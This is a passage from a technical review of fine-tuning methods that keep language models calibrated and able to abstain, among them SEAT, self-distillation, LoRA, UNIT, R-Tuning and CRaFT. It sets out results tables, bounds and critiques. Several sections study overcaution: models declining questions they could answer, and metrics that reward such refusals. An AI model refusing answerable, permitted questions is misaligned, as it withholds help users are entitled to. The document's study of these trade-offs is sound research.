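Shen and colleagues tested SEAT on two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with three sets of new facts. PISTOL has 400 questions about 20 invented contracts, TOFU has questions about 200 invented authors, and the third set covers news from the first half of 2025, after the models' training data ended. After training, they asked each model 187 unanswerable questions about made-up things, such as the rules of a sport called "ftszeqohwq". Human judges counted a response as an abstention only if it both admitted ignorance and referred to the question's subject.

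They compared SEAT with several alternatives. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that seem to matter most for an earlier ability. R-tuning adds expressions of doubt to the training answers the model is unsure of. Experience replay mixes the new facts with an equal number of questions that the model should decline. The table gives the share of the 187 questions on which each model abstained.

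| Model and new facts | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | EWC | R-tuning | Experience replay | SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PISTOL | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.806 | 0.954 |
| Llama, TOFU | 0 | 0.127 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.487 | 0.977 |
| Llama, news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.654 | 0.977 |
| Qwen, PISTOL | 0 | 0.047 | 0.079 | 0.052 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Qwen, TOFU | 0 | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.189 | 0.733 | 0.994 |
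| Qwen, news | 0 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.780 | 1.000 |

Full fine-tuning eliminated abstentions in every case. After fine-tuning on just a few hundred questions about contracts, Llama made up rules for a sport that doesn't exist. SEAT kept nearly all of the abstentions and did better than replay, even though replay trains on examples of the desired behaviour.

SEAT's lead over replay depends partly on how responses are judged. For Llama on PISTOL, the judges' scores put SEAT fifteen points ahead, but a simpler search for common phrases that admit ignorance put it only four points ahead (0.835 to 0.792). The judges also seem to have been lenient at times, accepting one response that describes at length how buyers and sellers usually agree on a shipping method and never plainly admits that the model doesn't know. But SEAT's lead was large by both measures in the other five rows.

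Models tuned with SEAT still answered 99.1% of a set of well-known factual questions correctly, so they had not simply learned to decline everything. For Llama tuned on PISTOL, scores on ten general tests were mostly within two points of the original model's, and TriviaQA rose from 51.0% to 57.6%.

### What each part of SEAT contributes

The ablations used Llama tuned on PISTOL. Full fine-tuning with the KL penalty scored 0.630. Sparse updating by random freezing, without the penalty, scored 0.806, which was as good as experience replay. Combining sparse updating with the penalty scored 0.954.

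Shen and colleagues also tried choosing the frozen weights more carefully. Freezing the smallest 80% raised the score for sparse updating alone to 0.858. Freezing the 80% most important for abstention raised it to 0.905, but they estimated importance on the same unanswerable questions they tested on. With the KL penalty added, all three choices scored about 0.95.

Sparse updating seems to preserve the model's uncertainty about subjects far from the training data, while the penalty seems to preserve it about subjects close to that data. When Shen and colleagues asked about a contract that was not in the training set, the model with sparse updating alone invented a delivery address in Brussels, while the SEAT model said it had no information about the contract. These answers fit that explanation, but they are single examples.

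SEAT's ablation tables don't include a version that applies the KL penalty to the original names. The results therefore can't show how much changing the names, SEAT's most distinctive feature, adds to an ordinary KL penalty.

The test may also favor the method, because Shen and colleagues generated the replacement names at random and many of the test questions contain random strings too. A model could do well by learning to abstain whenever a name looks like gibberish. Two results count against this explanation. Models tuned on one of the invented datasets abstained on at least 91% of questions about the other, and a Llama model tuned on PISTOL declined to answer a question about a real person, Kevin Farrell, and an event too recent for it to know about. A larger test using realistic names of unknown people would show whether the models rely on this shortcut.

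The SEAT paper measures abstention, not calibrated probabilities. Both base models had already learned to decline such questions during their developers' post-training, and SEAT preserves that behavior. The KL penalty could in principle also preserve the models' probabilities, because it compares whole distributions. But the paper reports no ECE or AUROC, so it does not show whether this happened.

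### What limited activation drift guarantees

Shen and colleagues support their method with a bound. Let A be a model's average tendency to abstain, from 0 to 1, on questions it should decline. Let h be the model's last internal activation before it computes its logits. Then

|A(tuned) − A(base)| ≤ L × ‖W‖ × average distance between h(tuned) and h(base).

W is the matrix that turns the activation into logits, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and L is the most that the tendency to abstain can change per unit of change in the logits. If L × ‖W‖ is 2 and the activations move by 0.05 on average, abstention can fall by at most 0.10. If they move by 3, the bound is 6, which is useless because abstention can't fall by more than 1.

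Small drift therefore guarantees that the model keeps abstaining, but large drift does not prove that it abstains less, because the activations may have moved in a direction unrelated to abstention. To check this, Shen and colleagues measured movement along a direction associated with abstention. With SEAT, activations for the training questions moved far along it, while those for unseen questions hardly moved.

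Two assumptions weaken the bound in practice. It assumes that training leaves W unchanged, but full fine-tuning can change it. The accompanying argument for sparse updating also compares single steps at the same learning rate, where freezing weights can only shorten the step, but in the experiments sparse updating used two to three times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. If the gradient is spread evenly over the weights, updating a random 20% of them shortens a plain gradient step to about 45% of its length, and tripling the learning rate then makes it longer than the full fine-tuning step. The measured drift is better evidence for SEAT than the proof.

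### Self-distillation with an earlier copy

Kaplan and colleagues tested a KL penalty after finding that their models lost about 15 points of accuracy on familiar facts while learning unfamiliar ones. They first trained the model for one pass on questions it could already answer, which taught it the format without new facts, and froze a copy as a "teacher". They then continued training on known and unknown facts together, with a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on the first-pass questions close to the teacher's. They call this self-distillation because the teacher is an earlier version of the model itself.

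With self-distillation, accuracy on other familiar facts fell by only about two points from its peak, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. The effect was similar in two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their accuracy on familiar facts ended at about 95% with self-distillation and 85% to 86% without it.

Self-distillation helped more with facts the model had been less sure of. On facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got right with some prompts but not others, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% with ordinary training and to 58% with self-distillation. Calibration matters most on these questions. If the model's confidence stayed the same while ordinary training lowered its accuracy by 21 points, it would become seriously overconfident. Kaplan and colleagues measured only whether the answers were right, so this overconfidence is a plausible inference.

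The results also depended on the choice of teacher. When the teacher was the model before any training, the student learned new facts more slowly and ended with the lowest accuracy on familiar ones. Staying as close as possible to the original therefore did not work best. The original had not yet learned the question format, and the penalty made it harder for the student to learn it. Among teachers frozen after the first pass, those frozen later protected familiar facts less.

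The penalty also worked when it covered only part of the distribution. Kaplan and colleagues restricted it to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, which held just over 90% of the teacher's probability. In one test, scores on familiar facts fell by about three points with this version, compared with about ten under ordinary training. Penalizing 76 random tokens was no better than using no penalty. The useful information is therefore in the relative probabilities of plausible answers, which also reflect a model's uncertainty about a fact.

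They also tested the method on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on 229 familiar facts fell from about 82% to 79.5% with ordinary training and rose to 85.2% with self-distillation. Instruction following improved about equally with both methods. The accuracy gap between the methods is 13 questions, so it supports the main result but doesn't make it much more precise.

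### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues found that realistic place names cause far more forgetting than random identifiers. It was unclear whether forgetting depends on how much a name overlaps with familiar names or only on whether it looks like a place. To test this, they made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two parts of each realistic name with random characters. They taught the model 10,000 facts with each kind. The similarity scores in the table compare the original model's activations for the invented names with those for real cities.

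| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic names, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic names, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The number of facts and the training procedure were the same in every row, so the amount of new material cannot explain the trend. The type of answer also made little difference. With a million facts, realistic place names led to a drop of 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

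To explain this, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as a single matrix that turns the activation for a subject (its "key") into scores for possible answers. Learning that the invented town Bergadena is in Greece changes this matrix, which also changes the scores for Milan:

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan ≈ learning rate × push towards "Greece" × overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan.

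The overlap here is a simple case of K in Ren and Sutherland's formula. If it is large, enough new facts can eventually push "Greece" above "Italy". The theory predicts that forgetting increases with

learning rate × √(number of new facts × average squared overlap),

and decreases with the original lead of the right answer over its closest rival. This agrees with the greater losses on facts the model was less sure of.

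The formula works less well when the number of facts varies. If the similarity scores in the table stand for overlap, a million random identifiers give 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, under the square root, while ten thousand realistic names give only about 5,000. The identifiers should cause far more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and the raw similarity scores may include something all names share that doesn't cause interference. The experiments are strong evidence that resemblance matters, but the theory does not yet predict how much forgetting to expect.

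The account also explains why a penalty on outputs can succeed where a penalty on weights fails. A weight penalty limits the total size of the update regardless of which facts the update disturbs, while a KL penalty acts on the scores of competing answers, where the interference occurs. Halfway through the network, activations for familiar places drifted by about 11% with ordinary training on realistic names but only about 5% with self-distillation. Training on random identifiers also produced 5%, so drift of that size seems to come from learning the format.

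If random names have little in common with real ones inside the network, SEAT's KL penalty on random names should mainly preserve the model's uncertainty about other random names. Replacing "Marie Duval" with another realistic name might better preserve its uncertainty about real people. But the developer would have to make sure the new name doesn't belong to someone described in the training data, or the penalty would hinder the model from learning about that person.

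### Closeness to a better-informed teacher

Several other methods are also called self-distillation, and not all of them preserve uncertainty. For low-loss tokens, Liu and colleagues took the targets from a reference model that ordinary SFT had already changed. Xie and colleagues use the term for training a model on answers sampled from itself. This protected accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with the model's own answers but fell to 83.1% with the dataset's answers. However, training on sampled answers does not directly keep the model's probabilities close to their old values.

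In a third method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the teacher is the same model with a worked example or solution added to its prompt. The student writes a response without that help, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the added help justifies the teacher's confidence but not the student's. Suppose the student would get a question right 60% of the time. The teacher has seen the solution, so it states a confidence near 100%, and the student learns to state the same.

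They tested this on science questions and tool use with Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B. SDFT raised average stated confidence in all four cases, for example from 0.971 to 0.996 for Qwen on tool use. Accuracy rose more than confidence, so the ECE fell in every case, though only from 0.324 to 0.321 for Qwen on tool use. They describe the higher confidence as worsening overconfidence, but these figures are more mixed.

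The clearest damage was to discrimination, which Zhang and colleagues measured as how often a right answer had strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as zero. It fell from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen on tool use, because nearly every answer then had the same stated confidence. Discrimination also fell for Olmo on science questions but rose in the other two cases.

In another experiment, Qwen was trained with SDFT on tool use and then on science questions. SDFT is designed to preserve old skills when a model is trained on one task after another, and accuracy on chemistry questions recovered. But the model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513, and when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had strictly higher confidence in only 23% of pairs. A developer who wants to keep the original uncertainty therefore needs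 a teacher that is given no information the deployed model will lack.

### What adapters protect by themselves

LoRA restricts the form of the weight update, so it might preserve uncertainty even without a penalty term. Some evidence supports this, including Zhu and colleagues' finding that LoRA almost prevented the rise in ECE during instruction tuning. In He and colleagues' tests, LoRA had a lower ECE than ordinary fine-tuning in five of six comparisons. The exception was common-sense questions from the familiar source, where LoRA's ECE was 0.051 and ordinary fine-tuning's was 0.014. LoRA was also two to four points less accurate on the familiar sources.

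The protection is much weaker when the model must memorise new facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA kept 83.4% accuracy on familiar facts, compared with 78.0% for ordinary training and 90.8% for self-distillation. In Shen and colleagues' tests, LoRA models abstained on at most 15% of unanswerable questions. Models trained with CLoRA, a variant that discourages updates that alter the model's existing outputs, abstained on at most 27%.

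The number of trainable weights does not explain these results. SEAT's sparse updating can change more than a billion weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter normally trains far less than 1% as many weights as the model has. Yet sparse updating on its own preserved 80.6% of abstentions on PISTOL, and LoRA preserved none. A small adapter can still change the model's response to every question that begins "What was", which is enough to make the model stop declining to answer.

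*C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA also often makes models overconfident when there are few training examples. *Bayesian low-rank adaptation for large language models* (2023) adds a Bayesian step to LoRA, treating the adapter's weights as uncertain instead of relying on a single best setting. It reports large improvements in the calibration of LLaMA 2 7B on six common-sense tasks. Such large improvements would not be possible if the adapter alone had kept the model well calibrated.

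### What each method gives up

In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, most of the methods used the same training mix of known and unknown facts, so we can compare their drawbacks directly. The table gives accuracy at the end of training for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with each weight-based method at its best setting.

| Method | New facts learned | Other familiar facts still right |
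|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Strong weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EWC | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| SFT without the unknown facts | not taught | 95.8% |

A much stronger version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to the model's weights, raised accuracy on familiar facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

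Training only the attention layers, which move information between words, protected familiar facts because the model learned almost nothing new. It still learned the format, answering 94.6% of the known questions in the training set correctly. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, gave nearly the same results as ordinary SFT. Freezing is a reasonable choice when a developer wants to change a model's style without teaching it facts. The paper is inconsistent about how much to freeze. According to one appendix, training all the attention layers did not prevent forgetting, but training a single type of attention matrix did. In the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both worked. The appendix's claim may apply to the larger models.

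SEAT appears to limit learning even less than self-distillation does, since its models reproduced 98.7% to 100% of the wording of the training answers. But that score measures recall of the training set, so it doesn't show whether a model could use a new fact when a question is phrased differently. SEAT also requires the base model's predictions on an altered copy of every example, which adds computation at each training step.

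Self-distillation may also harm calibration in a way that accuracy doesn't reveal. Its penalty applies to the same tokens that teach the new facts, so training pulls the model's predictions toward both the label and the teacher's predictions. With Kaplan and colleagues' settings, and if both losses average over the same tokens, the probability of a previously unlikely answer would settle between 0.5 and about 0.63. That is high enough to make it the model's first choice, but a model that is right about 93% of the new facts and gives each a probability near 0.6 is badly underconfident about them.

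## What happens when uncertainty detection is wrong?

Masking, several of the auxiliary losses and "I don't know" labels all need an uncertainty detector, whereas keeping a model close to its base version requires no judgement about individual tokens. The detector can miss a token that the model is unsure of, or wrongly flag something the model knows.

If the detector misses an uncertain token, that token gets ordinary SFT, so the model grows more confident in the label with every pass, as in the botanist example. This is no worse than using no protection.

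The harm from a false alarm depends on the method. Masking only stops the model from learning from the masked token. This matters little if the token is the name of a town that the model already gives a probability of 0.95, but it matters more if the token belongs to a new step of reasoning. An auxiliary loss can make the model less confident about a fact it knows, as PRISM's penalty can when a familiar birthplace has a mistaken risk score. Rewriting the target is the most damaging because it teaches the model to say "I don't know" when it would have answered correctly.

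### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a training set has 10,000 target tokens, of which 500 are beyond the model's knowledge. A detector that catches 80% of these and raises false alarms on 10% of the rest will correctly flag 400 tokens and wrongly flag 950. Only 30% of its flags are correct, and it misses 100 tokens. If the false alarm rate were 1%, it would wrongly flag 95 tokens, and 81% of its flags would be correct.

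If the first detector's scores for known and unknown tokens follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93, close to that of the best probes Ahdritz and colleagues trained. A developer could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector would then catch only about 42% of the unknown tokens. The table compares the two thresholds with using no detector, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm.

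| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 | 5,000 |
| High threshold (42% caught, 1% false alarms) | 290 | 95 | 385 | 2,995 |
| Low threshold (80% caught, 10% false alarms) | 100 | 950 | 1,050 | 1,950 |

When the two errors cost the same, the low threshold is worse than having no detector. It becomes the better setting once a miss costs more than 4.5 times as much as a false alarm. In general, flagging a token pays if

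probability that the token is unknown > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The probability cut-off for flagging uncertainty is 50% when a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, and about 9% when a miss does ten times as much harm. Masking can use a lower cut-off than rewriting targets because its false alarms do less harm. These cut-offs require the detector's probabilities to be calibrated, but many detectors produce only a ranking.

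### Why the errors do not average out

If a detector's mistakes were random, training would cancel many of them. If 5% of a group of questions that look alike to the model were beyond its knowledge, the first detector would label 13.5% of the group "I don't know". Cross-entropy would then train the model to give that response a probability of about 0.135, so its most likely response would still be an answer. But if the detector flags most questions about obscure people because their names are rare, "I don't know" becomes the most likely response to all of them, including those the model could have answered.

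False alarms cluster on rare names and, if the detector uses entropy, on text that could be worded in many ways. Misses cluster on falsehoods to which the model assigns high probability. If the training text repeats such a falsehood, the detector treats it as familiar and does not flag it, so training reinforces it.

Models may also fail to detect their ignorance when a subject is familiar. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline questions they could not answer. Their version of Qwen3 8B declined 94.5% of questions about invented entities but only 67.6% of questions that contradict common sense, which mostly concern real things. They suggest that known names create an illusion of knowledge. However, the gap was much smaller for Llama 3 8B (98.2% and 92.4%), and the two tests also differ in ways other than familiarity.

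A network can learn the pattern in the errors it is trained on. In image classification, *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (2019) reports that when wrong labels coincide with some feature of the images, a network with the option to abstain learns to associate that feature with unreliable labels. This is useful if the network should abstain on such images. But if uncertainty detection raises false alarms on rare names, the same kind of learning would make a language model express uncertainty about facts because of how the names look.

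### UNIT: a detector that writes the training text

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, present UNIT, which turns a detector's output directly into training text. They split each human-written response into its smallest factual claims and score each claim with a measure called claim-conditioned probability (CCP). At every token, the model to be tuned supplies its most likely alternatives, and a second model judges whether each one keeps the claim's meaning, contradicts it or does neither. Then

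CCP of a token = probability of alternatives that keep the meaning / probability of alternatives that keep or contradict it,

uncertainty of a claim = 1 − the product of its tokens' CCP values.

Suppose the response says "She was born in Lyon", and the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.40, "Marseille" 0.35 and "a" 0.25. "A" might begin "a small village", which neither repeats nor contradicts the claim, so CCP leaves it out. The CCP of "Lyon" is then 0.40/(0.40 + 0.35) = 0.53. If the other words all have a CCP of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. CCP should also avoid most false alarms over wording, because an alternative that keeps the meaning, such as "basically" for "essentially", adds no uncertainty.

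UNIT's threshold is crude because it flags the most uncertain quarter of claims in the dataset, regardless of how many the model doesn't know. If the model doesn't know 5% of the claims, at most a fifth of the flags can be correct. If it doesn't know 60%, UNIT would miss more than half of those even if it ranked the claims perfectly by uncertainty.

UNIT has two versions. UNITcut removes the flagged claims and has GPT-4o join the others into a new response. UNITref keeps the original response and adds a "reflection" that lists the flagged claims as uncertain. If there are no flagged claims, the reflection expresses confidence in the whole response, and if there are more than ten, it expresses doubt about most of it.

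Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B for three passes on LFRQA, a set of about 14,000 long answers to factual questions, with and without LIMA. They then asked the models for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 things with no Wikipedia page. Truthfulness is the percentage of claims that a fact-checking system accepts. GPT-4o scores informativeness by comparing each response with one from a model tuned on LIMA, ignoring correctness. A score of 50 means the two are equally informative. The table shows the biography results with all of LFRQA, leaving out UNITref's reflections.

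| Model and training data | Truthfulness: SFT | UNITcut | UNITref | Informativeness: SFT | UNITcut | UNITref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LFRQA | 50.2 | 70.5 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8 | 64.3 | 45.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen, LFRQA | 49.6 | 54.4 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 39.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6 | 49.9 | 46.9 | 36.3 | 44.7 | 43.4 |

UNITcut raised truthfulness in all 32 comparisons, which also covered smaller portions of LFRQA and the second test. Informativeness always fell for Llama but rose for Qwen in 11 of 16 comparisons. On average, UNITref did not significantly change either score, as expected, because its training data contains the same answers as SFT's. But its individual truthfulness scores on biographies changed by between −5.4 and +7.7 points. Variation between runs may therefore explain much of UNITcut's advantage in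 a single Qwen comparison, but not the gains of 10 to 21 points in seven of the eight Llama biography comparisons.

These gains do not show how much the detector contributed. A model that learns to give shorter answers can leave out its riskiest claims, which raises the percentage of its claims that are true even if the deleted training claims were poorly chosen. Deleting a random quarter of the training claims would test this, but the experiments have no such control.

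The reflections show the detector's errors more directly. Wu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims the model flags and the share of true claims it leaves unflagged. Random flagging scores 50%, and Llama trained on LFRQA scored only 54% on biographies. If it flagged 25% of its true claims, it would flag about 33% of its false ones, so a reader who checked only the flagged claims would miss about two-thirds of the false ones. An appendix reverses the formula, so that flagging true claims raises the score, but this is presumably a mistake.

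The low score has two causes. The model learned much, but not all, of what CCP would flag, scoring 69% when judged against CCP's verdicts instead of the facts. CCP was also poor at identifying false claims. Applied directly to the model's claims, with the threshold that worked best on them, it scored 64%. Across all settings, this upper bound ranged from 57% to 66%, so even a model that copied CCP perfectly would leave many false claims unflagged.

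CCP also fails in predictable cases. If a model wrongly computes a = 3 and then correctly adds 1 to get b = 4, CCP may flag only the first step, because it scores each step given the text before it. It also cannot check facts in tables. Wu and colleagues therefore apply it only to requests for information, which make up 171 of LIMA's 1,022 examples.

### R-Tuning and labels that depend on how one asks

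Another approach, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), starts from the model's answers instead of claims in existing text. It asks the model each training question once, keeps the correct answer in the training example, and adds "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The paper scores the result by average precision (AP), which is high when the most confident answers are the right ones. R-Tuning had a higher AP than ordinary SFT in 10 of 12 comparisons, although three of the gains were below half a point.

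R-Tuning-U, a variant of R-Tuning, needs no correct answers to create its labels. It samples ten answers to each question, computes their entropy, and marks the most uncertain half of the questions "unsure". Across three models and two test splits, its average precision (AP) was higher than R-Tuning's in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, but in only two of six on MMLU. Marking a fixed half of the questions is also hard to justify for a weak model. OpenLLaMA 3B had an AP of about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, which suggests that it was mostly guessing, yet R-Tuning-U would still mark half of its training questions "sure".

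If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a label based on a single answer will be wrong 30% of the time. Sampling more answers reduces this randomness, but the developer must then decide how many have to be right for the question to count as known. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers and usually required all of them to be right. By that standard, a question the model gets right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of being labeled "known".

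Llama 2 7B, trained to decline every question labelled unknown, also declined about 43% of the TriviaQA questions labelled known. Training with DPO on the same kind of labels raised correct answers from 28.6% to 39.3% of all questions but cut appropriate refusals from 46.2% to 38.6%. The training method therefore affects the balance between declining known questions and answering unknown ones, even when the labelling rule stays the same.

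The right target also depends on the available documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sets it according to what the model knows when combined with retrieved text. A model might need to refuse a question about a botanist if it doesn't have her biography and answer if it does, so a fixed label for the question would be wrong in one of those settings.

Labels can also become outdated as the model trains. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. The probability of the right option rose for 69% of the MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5. Many of these rises may have been too small for the model to count as knowing the answer, and in most of their TriviaQA tests only about 12% of the corresponding questions improved. Some of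 the "I don't know" labels would still be false alarms by the time the model trained on them.

The CRaFT method removes questions on which the model's accuracy is rising. It also removes many pairs of similar questions with opposite labels, by keeping the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown questions on which it is least certain. This makes the labels more consistent, but it tends to exclude questions the model answers confidently but wrongly, which are the ones most needed as refusal examples.

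CRaFT was designed to reduce unnecessary refusals, but in seven of eight comparisons it produced fewer right answers than training on labels based on correctness alone. For Llama 3 on MMLU, right answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3% and wrong answers from 21.6% to 9.6%. CRaFT is better here if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 0.9 right answers. In their score, Zhu and colleagues weight it at two, the untuned model's ratio of right to wrong answers. A hospital might use a much higher weight and a quiz app a lower one.

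### Experiments with better and worse labels

Few experiments vary the detector's quality while holding the rest of the training fixed. Cheng and colleagues came close in one test, which trained Llama 2 7B on labels describing what a different model knew, then scored it against labels describing what it knew itself. The table gives percentages of all TriviaQA test questions.

| Model that supplied the labels | Answered correctly | Declined, unknown | Declined, known | Answered wrongly |
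|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | 28.6 | 46.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 3.3 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 8.9 | 53.1 | 36.4 | 1.7 |

Borrowed labels nearly doubled the unnecessary refusals in the worst case, but they also contained more "I don't know" examples. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and found that lowering the share of "I don't know" labels was enough on its own to make both right and wrong answers more common. The extra refusals may therefore have come from the additional "I don't know" examples as well as from errors in the borrowed labels.

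An and colleagues also tested detector quality more directly. They trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would answer correctly, used it to label new questions, and sorted the questions by distance from the probe's decision boundary. Close to the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on equal-sized groups of questions at different distances. Their reliability score combines how well a model answers what it knows and how well it declines the rest. On TriviaQA, the score was 77.6 after training on the farthest quarter of questions, 74.6 after training on a middle quarter, and 73.2 after training on the nearest.

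Labels that were often little better than guesses lowered the score by only about four points. This fits the argument that scattered errors partly cancel out, although the groups also differed in the questions they contained. Too little data did more harm than noisy labels. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% of questions gave a score of 68.1, compared with 75.4 when keeping 75%. A detector that discards every doubtful example can therefore be worse than one that lets some errors through.

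What the detector measures may matter as much as its accuracy. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of choosing which claims to train on. One kept claims that reference documents supported, and the other kept claims that a probe on the model's hidden states predicted to be true. The probe-based filter improved factuality more. A claim can be true and well documented but still unfamiliar to the model, so a fact-checker is an imperfect substitute for an uncertainty detector.

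Cleaning the labels afterwards is difficult when the errors look plausible. *AutoRefine* (2026), a paper on judging computer code, flipped a quarter of its pass-or-fail labels at random and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to set aside doubtful ones. On one set, where defects were often visible in the code, label noise fell from 24.9% to 20.4%. On another, where they were not, it fell from 25.2% to 14.0%, but discarding every "fail" label would have reduced it as much. The model kept 29 of the 33 failing changes that carried a false "pass" label, partly because it was instructed to favour keeping good changes. The experiment did not test a language model's calibration after training on the corrupted labels.

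For a direct test, researchers would first build reliable labels by checking many answers, given under several prompts, against the truth. They would then add misses and false alarms at known rates, first at random and then concentrated on rare names or confident falsehoods. They would train the same model separately with a mask, an auxiliary loss and rewritten targets, keeping the number of flags constant and including random flags as a control. Measuring ECE, AUROC and unnecessary refusals on new questions, over several training runs, would show how accurate a detector must be for each method to do more good than harm.

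## When do these methods fail even if detection is accurate?

Even a perfect detector describes the model only as it was when the detector ran. Training then changes which questions the model can answer correctly. Users also ask about subjects outside the training set, and developers may fine-tune the model again. So even if every flag is correct at the start, a method can produce a model with the wrong confidence, or one that contains useful information about its uncertainty but doesn't express it.

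### Confidence that goes out of date

Suppose a base model is right on 60 of 100 questions about botanists and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Fine-tuning teaches it the answers to 50 of the questions. It now gets all 50 right but still only 30 of the other 50, so its accuracy rises to 80%. The table compares three ways its confidence might look afterwards.

| Confidence after fine-tuning | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
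|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer, as before | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 for the 50 learned answers, 0.6 for the rest | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

A method that kept the old confidence would leave the model underconfident by 20 points. Raising confidence to 0.8 on every answer would fix only the calibration. To produce the results in the bottom row, training has to raise confidence on the learned facts and leave it unchanged elsewhere. A detector that runs before training can't identify which facts the model will learn. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation could also leave the model underconfident on the new facts it teaches.

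"I don't know" labels go out of date in the same way, a problem Zhu and colleagues call "dynamic conflict". To find such labels, their CRaFT method runs a short round of "rehearsal training", then drops the questions on which the model improves.

Longer rehearsals can make more labels out of date. On TriviaQA, after a rehearsal of 8,000 examples, the model improved on 22.5% of the questions it had mostly answered wrong, nearly twice the share after 200 examples. On MMLU, the length of the rehearsal made little difference.

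It is less clear that these labels cause models to decline too often. One CRaFT ablation applies the rehearsal filter without the filter that selects questions by certainty. In all eight comparisons (two models on four tests), this produced fewer right answers than training on labels based on correctness alone. If outdated labels were a major cause of unnecessary refusals, removing them should have produced more. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, right answers fell from 45.4% to 43.0% and wrong answers from 13.2% to 11.2%. The number of "I don't know" examples was the same, so the filter may have replaced doubtful examples with clearer ones that taught the model to decline more firmly.

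Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) leave the problem open in *GRAIT*, a successor to CRaFT. Their method uses gradients to choose and weight "I don't know" examples, but they acknowledge that it treats training as static.

Some evaluations also rely on outdated labels of what a model knows. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) labels a question as known or unknown by whether the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning, and An and colleagues do the same. Suppose the original model got 100 questions wrong, and the tuned model has learned to answer 30 of them, declines 50 and gets 20 wrong. An and colleagues measure the share of unknown questions a model declines, but they leave out the ones it answers correctly, so this model scores 50/70, or 71%. If it had declined those 30 as well, it would have scored 80/100, or 80%. A model can therefore score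 higher by declining questions it has learned to answer.

### Shielding new facts from training

The tokens that carry new facts are the ones the model is unsure of, so masking every uncertain token also masks everything the model was supposed to learn. Better detection makes this worse, because an inaccurate detector misses some of these tokens and the model can still learn from them. The poor Amharic translations that STM produced are an example.

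Such a mask may not even help calibration, because the model then trains only on what it already knows. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that this kind of data caused the most overconfidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal-sized sets of elementary science questions, ranging from all unknown to all known. Calibration generally worsened as the share of known questions rose, both on science questions from the same source and on two other tests. Accuracy and confidence rose together when all the questions were unknown. With only known questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps but confidence kept climbing, until it averaged above 85% for both right and wrong answers. After 600 steps, the AUROC was 0.85 with unknown questions and 0.77 with known ones.

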